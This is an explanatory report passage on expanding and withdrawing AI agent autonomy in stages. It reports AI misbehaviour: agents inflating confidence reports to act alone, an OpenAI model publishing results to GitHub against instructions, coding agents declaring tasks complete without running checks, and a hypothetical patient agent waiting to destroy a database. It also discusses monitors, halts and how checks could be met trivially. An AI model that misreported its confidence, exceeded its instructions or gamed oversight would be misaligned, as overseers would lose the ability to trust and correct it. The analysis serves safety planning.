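With a threshold of 95% and a reward of 0.04, the agent maximizes its total reward by reporting 95% for every task on which its true chance is between 75% and 95%. Training that increases total reward can push it towards doing this even if it does not intend to deceive anyone.

A deployer that knows the size of the reward can compensate by raising the threshold by √*v*. If *v* is 0.04, it would require a report of 90% to let through only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success. The reports would still be inflated, but the right tasks would get through. The correction stops working when the raised threshold exceeds 100%. For a true requirement of 99.99%, *v* could be no more than one hundred-millionth, so the correction is least useful for actions that require near-certain success, where a deployer most needs it.

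Lovén and colleagues call their result a trilemma. If some of an agent's most useful actions fall below the threshold, the agent can achieve any two of three goals, but not all three: being as helpful as possible, reporting its confidence accurately and acting with full autonomy. For example, it could report honestly and let people decide the uncertain cases, or keep its autonomy by choosing safer but less useful actions. Experiments with 540 configurations supported the predictions, and two more families of models gave similar results.

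The theorem applies only where the agent gains from acting alone. A developer can accidentally create that incentive by rewarding finished tasks, because a refused request leaves a task unfinished. Overstatement can also be slow to detect. Lovén and colleagues derive a bound showing that about 15,000 results are enough to detect an overstatement of two percentage points with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Detecting an overstatement of one percentage point takes about four times as many.

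They propose two remedies. The deployer can decide in advance which tasks the agent must hand over to someone competent, and enforce those handovers. Alternatively, a separate model that isn't rewarded for autonomy can supply the confidence estimates. That model needs as much information about the action as the agent has, and even small errors in its estimates will let some unsafe actions through.

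The company could grant the maintenance agent permission based on the measured record for each kind of change, and use the agent's reports only to restrict that permission. Under these incentives the agent gains nothing by understating its confidence, so when it reports doubt about a routine update, the company has good reason to send the update to an engineer.

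## Expanding and withdrawing autonomy in stages

The company can measure how often the maintenance agent fails while engineers approve its changes, but it can't observe how the agent performs without approval until it lets the agent make some changes unapproved. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a developer needs data from large-scale use to be confident that its cars are safe, but needs that confidence to justify large-scale use. The usual solution is to grant a little autonomy and extend it as evidence comes in.

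### Deploying before the evidence is complete

Many developers aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning that their cars are safer than human drivers. Before release, a developer may have good reason to expect this without being confident of it. Koopman and Wagner imagine a test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. If 50 kinds of dangerous event each happened once in 100 million miles, the recordings would probably miss about 18 of them, and the cars would meet one of those 18 every five or six million miles.

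Their alternative, a positive trust balance, lets a developer deploy on a reasonable expectation of safety if it makes up for the missing confidence by testing as much as is practical, following sound engineering practice, acting on feedback from real use, and having a strong safety culture. The feedback has to include near misses, which are usually more common than crashes and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Wagner also rule out setting a low initial standard and relying on later updates to fix the bugs.

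An outsider can check the testing and engineering before release, but the feedback is useful only if the developer acts on it later. A developer that promises to respond to near misses may hesitate when this means taking thousands of cars off the road. Its promise is more credible if it says in advance which events would make it stop.

### How far a clean start carries

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a failure-free start can justify, a process they call "confidence bootstrapping". They ask how likely the next stretch of operation is to pass without a failure, rather than estimating the failure rate.

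Suppose the company is 90% confident from the start that its agent has no faults that could cause a failure. If so, the agent will never fail. Otherwise it has some unknown failure rate *q*, and the method uses whichever value gives the most pessimistic forecast. After *n* clean actions, the chance of *n* more is

(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

where *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ is the chance that a faulty agent would have got through the first *n*. The result is lowest when *x* is about 0.49, which makes it 97.4%. A much worse agent would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably get through the next *n* actions too. If the next stage is only a tenth as long, the exponent 2 becomes 1.1 and the lowest value rises to about 99.6%.

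Littlewood and Strigini, who assumed no prior knowledge, put the chance of repeating a clean run at only 50%. Most of the 97.4% therefore comes from the company's initial confidence, which needs its own evidence. Longer forecasts depend even more on initial confidence. To be 95% confident of another clean run of the same length, a deployer needs about 82% initial confidence. It needs 93% for a run ten times as long and almost 95% for one a hundred times as long.

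Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence the *confidence horizon*. With 90% initial confidence and a 95% requirement, the horizon is about three times the amount of clean operation so far, so two clean weeks would justify six more at the same pace. Expansion uses up the horizon faster, so if the company kept adding copies of the agent at a steady rate, a clean year would justify only about one more year instead of three.

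Expanding a fleet gradually keeps the horizon longer. In one example, a manufacturer that has been testing five vehicles starts adding ten a month, and its horizon drops to 10 months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

Few people could be 90% confident that a large neural network has no faults. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about cars on public roads, and suggest relying instead on confidence that the failure rate is below some very low limit. If the company is 90% confident that the maintenance agent fails at most once in a million changes, a week without failures gives at least a 97.3% chance that the next week will have none. After a year without failures, the minimum chance for the next year is only 92.4%, partly because an agent that fails on average once in a million changes would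 have a 5% chance of failing during a year's 52,000 changes.

The method assumes above all that the agent and its tasks stay the same, so the forecast no longer applies once the developer replaces the model. It also assumes that failures are independent and that people notice them.

The calculation no longer applies after a single failure, because the failure proves that the agent has faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning. After enough driving, though, even an acceptably safe car will have accidents, and the developer then needs other methods.

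Koopman rejects this justification for testing on public roads. In a talk announced on the blog Safe Autonomy (2022), Koopman argues that bootstrapping from accident-free testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer has reason to think that the car is "probably perfect". The calculation supports part of this objection, because if the car has a 10% chance of having a dangerous fault, the developer may discover the fault only when it injures someone who never agreed to the test.

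The maintenance agent's ordinary failures are different, since the company bears most of the loss and can afford a few $50,000 mistakes. Disasters are too damaging to learn about by letting them happen. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on testing. The company could apply this by stopping any expansion of the agent's autonomy whenever a claim in the safety case turns out to be false. If the safety case includes the claim that the agent can't log in to the backup server, and an engineer discovers that it can, the company should stop even though no change has gone wrong.

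### Low stakes as a test of the agent

Confidence bootstrapping treats failures as accidents. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies whether starting cautiously can also protect partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each can cooperate or betray the other.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, analyse a version with a manager and a worker. In each period the manager chooses how important a project to assign, and the worker either cooperates or ends the relationship by betraying the manager. Gains and losses are proportional to the project's importance. Some workers gain so much from betrayal that they will eventually betray. They do it early, when it causes little harm, if the stakes rise slowly, but wait if the stakes rise quickly. In equilibrium the manager starts small and raises the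 stakes gradually, and can eventually cooperate fully with good workers however pessimistic the manager was at first.

Hua and Watson also cite laboratory experiments in which people who knew little about each other's motives built trust by starting small. According to *Starting Small and Commitment*, good and bad partners separate quickly in the most efficient equilibria, but more slowly if the partners can renegotiate their plan. A company might therefore learn more by keeping to a schedule than by speeding up whenever things go well.

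A simplified example shows how slow the schedule may have to be. Suppose a strategic agent gains nothing from honest work, gains from misconduct in proportion to the stakes, and values a gain next week at *δ* times the same gain today. It will misbehave now only if the stakes grow by a factor of no more than 1/*δ* a week. If *δ* is 0.9, the company would need about 66 weeks to move from $50,000 tasks to $50 million tasks. If *δ* is 0.99, it would need about 13 years. If the agent doesn't mind waiting at all, any planned increase gives it a reason to wait.

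Watson's models also assume that a bad partner gains something from a small betrayal. An agent that wants only to destroy the customer database gains nothing by ruining a software update, so its good behaviour on low-stakes work is no evidence of its aims. The strategic agent's clean record likewise left the company's suspicion at 5%. An agent that expects the developer to replace it soon has a reason to act early, unless it expects its successor to share its aims. Starting small can expose impatient or careless agents, but the company still needs safeguards that would hold if a patient agent attacked.

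### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is giving AI systems that prescribe medicines more autonomy in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot, begun on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

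If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, and would have noticed any, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 patients without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. At an error rate of 3%, about 12 of the 400 patients in the second stage would receive a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. This may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. But 100 patients without an error would be weak grounds for letting it prescribe a drug that could be fatal if given to the wrong patient.

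The weekly samples are better at detecting a sudden deterioration than a low, steady error rate. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. At an error rate of 0.6%, they would find a mistake about once every eight weeks. If an update raised the rate to 10%, they would find about two a week.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, says physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. The second arrangement would provide much more evidence about each class. If 250 clean renewals were spread evenly over ten classes,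 the bound for any one class would be about 11%, whereas 250 in each class would give about 1.2%.

The early results were mixed. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Some of the disagreements may be differences of opinion between competent doctors. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who might be lenient, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

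A disagreement rate of 9% is a good reason to base the move to the next stage on what physicians found in their reviews, not just on whether they completed a fixed number. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described these results.

### Taking autonomy back

OpenAI has withdrawn autonomy from one of its models and later restored part of it. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) concerns a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

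OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole session rather than each action separately, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

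The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work better against known problems. It is weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of incident. Restoring only limited access was therefore a sensible precaution. The pause could not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

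In November, after another pause in the autumn, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more formal set of controls. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The maintenance agent makes a change about every ten minutes, so it would usually make no further changes in that time. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In the earlier case of an OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person had started reviewing it.

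A regulator can also withdraw autonomy from part of an agent's work. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's report on the company's crash record, several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

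California acted on near misses, the kind of warning that Koopman and Wagner want developers to use. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes was not a strong argument against the ban, because a fault that appears only in freeway construction closures would hardly affect a rate calculated over all of Waymo's miles. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban puts passengers who switch to human drivers in more danger.

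### Autonomy levels and automatic demotion

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose rules of this kind for coding agents. Their scheme has five levels of autonomy, and an agent must produce specific evidence before reaching each one.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | Apply every change | None |
| 1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve its work | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how often work ends without a check |
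| 2 | Edit files and hand them back without approval of each step | Review unverified or disputed claims | A check or a warning for every claim, few unchecked results and no leaked credentials |
| 3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on one another | Audit samples | Traceable hand-offs, and checks behind at least 95% of claims that a task is complete |
| 4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | Signed records of origin, independently tested results and a log that people can replay |

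An agent earns a level of autonomy for one class of task. It loses that level automatically if repeated tests or results from real use cross a threshold, as might happen after a model upgrade. Because the demotion is automatic, nobody has to argue for it while a deadline is approaching.

Khan and Kumar K S also measured a coding agent's work in 45 real sessions. When the agent declared a task complete after editing files, it had run a check first only 42% of the time, far below the 95% required for level 3. About 23% of episodes with code edits ended without any check after the last edit. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams may get very different figures.

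A more basic weakness of the proposed measure is that the prototype can detect that a check ran, but not whether the code passed. An agent could therefore meet the 95% target with trivial or even failed checks. Khan and Kumar K S plan to record the outcomes, which levels 2 and above would need. They have not tested whether the levels reduce harm, and their thresholds don't depend on how serious a failure would be.

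### How users extend autonomy in practice

Users of coding agents already extend autonomy without formal levels. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

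This looks like an informal version of confidence bootstrapping. If a user has seen 750 sessions without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 250 on the rate of serious failures per session. That might be enough for code that the user can easily restore, but not for a customer database.

The data do not show that good experiences caused the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own text, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit a preference they already had. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

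In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for several of its plans to "auto mode", in which the agent can work longer without asking for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suggests approval can also become a habit. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

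If that result holds in ordinary use, the new default could make the agent both safer and more convenient. It also gives the agent, on a user's first day, a degree of autonomy that other users granted only after hundreds of sessions, so the new user relies on Anthropic's measurements instead of their own experience. Anthropic has far more data than any one user, but a company with unusual systems would need to know whether that data includes work like its own.

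### What a rule for delegation should specify

Suppose the company writes a rule that lets the maintenance agent install routine updates without approval. The rule should define its scope by the agent's version, tasks, permissions and pace. The limit on pace, which is easy to overlook, matters because ten copies of the agent would install a year's updates in about five weeks. The scope should also exclude access to the backup server at every stage, because a patient strategic agent might give no warning before using that access.

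The evidence for expanding autonomy should include results as well as quantities, since an agent could complete 30,000 updates and ruin a hundred of them. For ordinary bad changes, the company could require 30,000 updates without a noticed failure, as the cost rule requires. For disasters, it could require that a red team try and fail to destroy the database and its backups.

The permission should expire unless the company renews it. The agent has made 40,000 routine updates with no recorded failures, during a period when engineers would have noticed about three quarters of any failures. Suppose the company was 90% confident from the start that the agent ruins at most one update in a million. If the agent isn't strategic, the worst-case chance that the next 20,000 updates will all succeed is then about 96%. That chance would fall below 95% if the permission lasted longer than about 35 weeks,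 so the six-month limit in the company's safety case is reasonable. The permission should end sooner if the developer replaces the model.

Triggers for withdrawing autonomy have to distinguish bad luck from a bad agent. Suppose a good agent ruins one update in 100,000, a bad one ruins one in 1,000, and the company notices every failure. If the company withdraws permission after one bad update, a good agent has about a one-in-three chance of losing it within a year. If it waits for two bad updates within 13 weeks, a good agent has only about a 0.5% chance of losing permission in a given 13-week period. A bad agent would typically fail a second time in less than three weeks, costing another $50,000.

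Restoring approvals for a month costs about $17,000, so the stricter trigger is worth its false alarms only if the company sees more than about a 10% chance that the agent will turn out to be bad within the year. The chance could easily be that high just after a model upgrade, so the company might use the stricter trigger at first and relax it later. When the risk is a disaster, a single warning is reason enough to stop, whether it is an attempt to reach the backup server or the discovery that the agent has permissions it should not have.

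The rule should also specify who can halt the agent, what level of approval is reinstated, and what evidence would restore the permission. A repair and a successful replay might justify a new trial period after a failure, but not an immediate return to full autonomy.

The company must still be able to do the work it takes back. If it has dismissed the engineers who used to approve changes, or they are badly out of practice, it can't restore the approvals. It could rehearse a withdrawal before the first stage begins and measure how long the handover takes. If the handover takes a day, the engineers will start with a backlog of about 110 routine updates, which will take nine hours to review.
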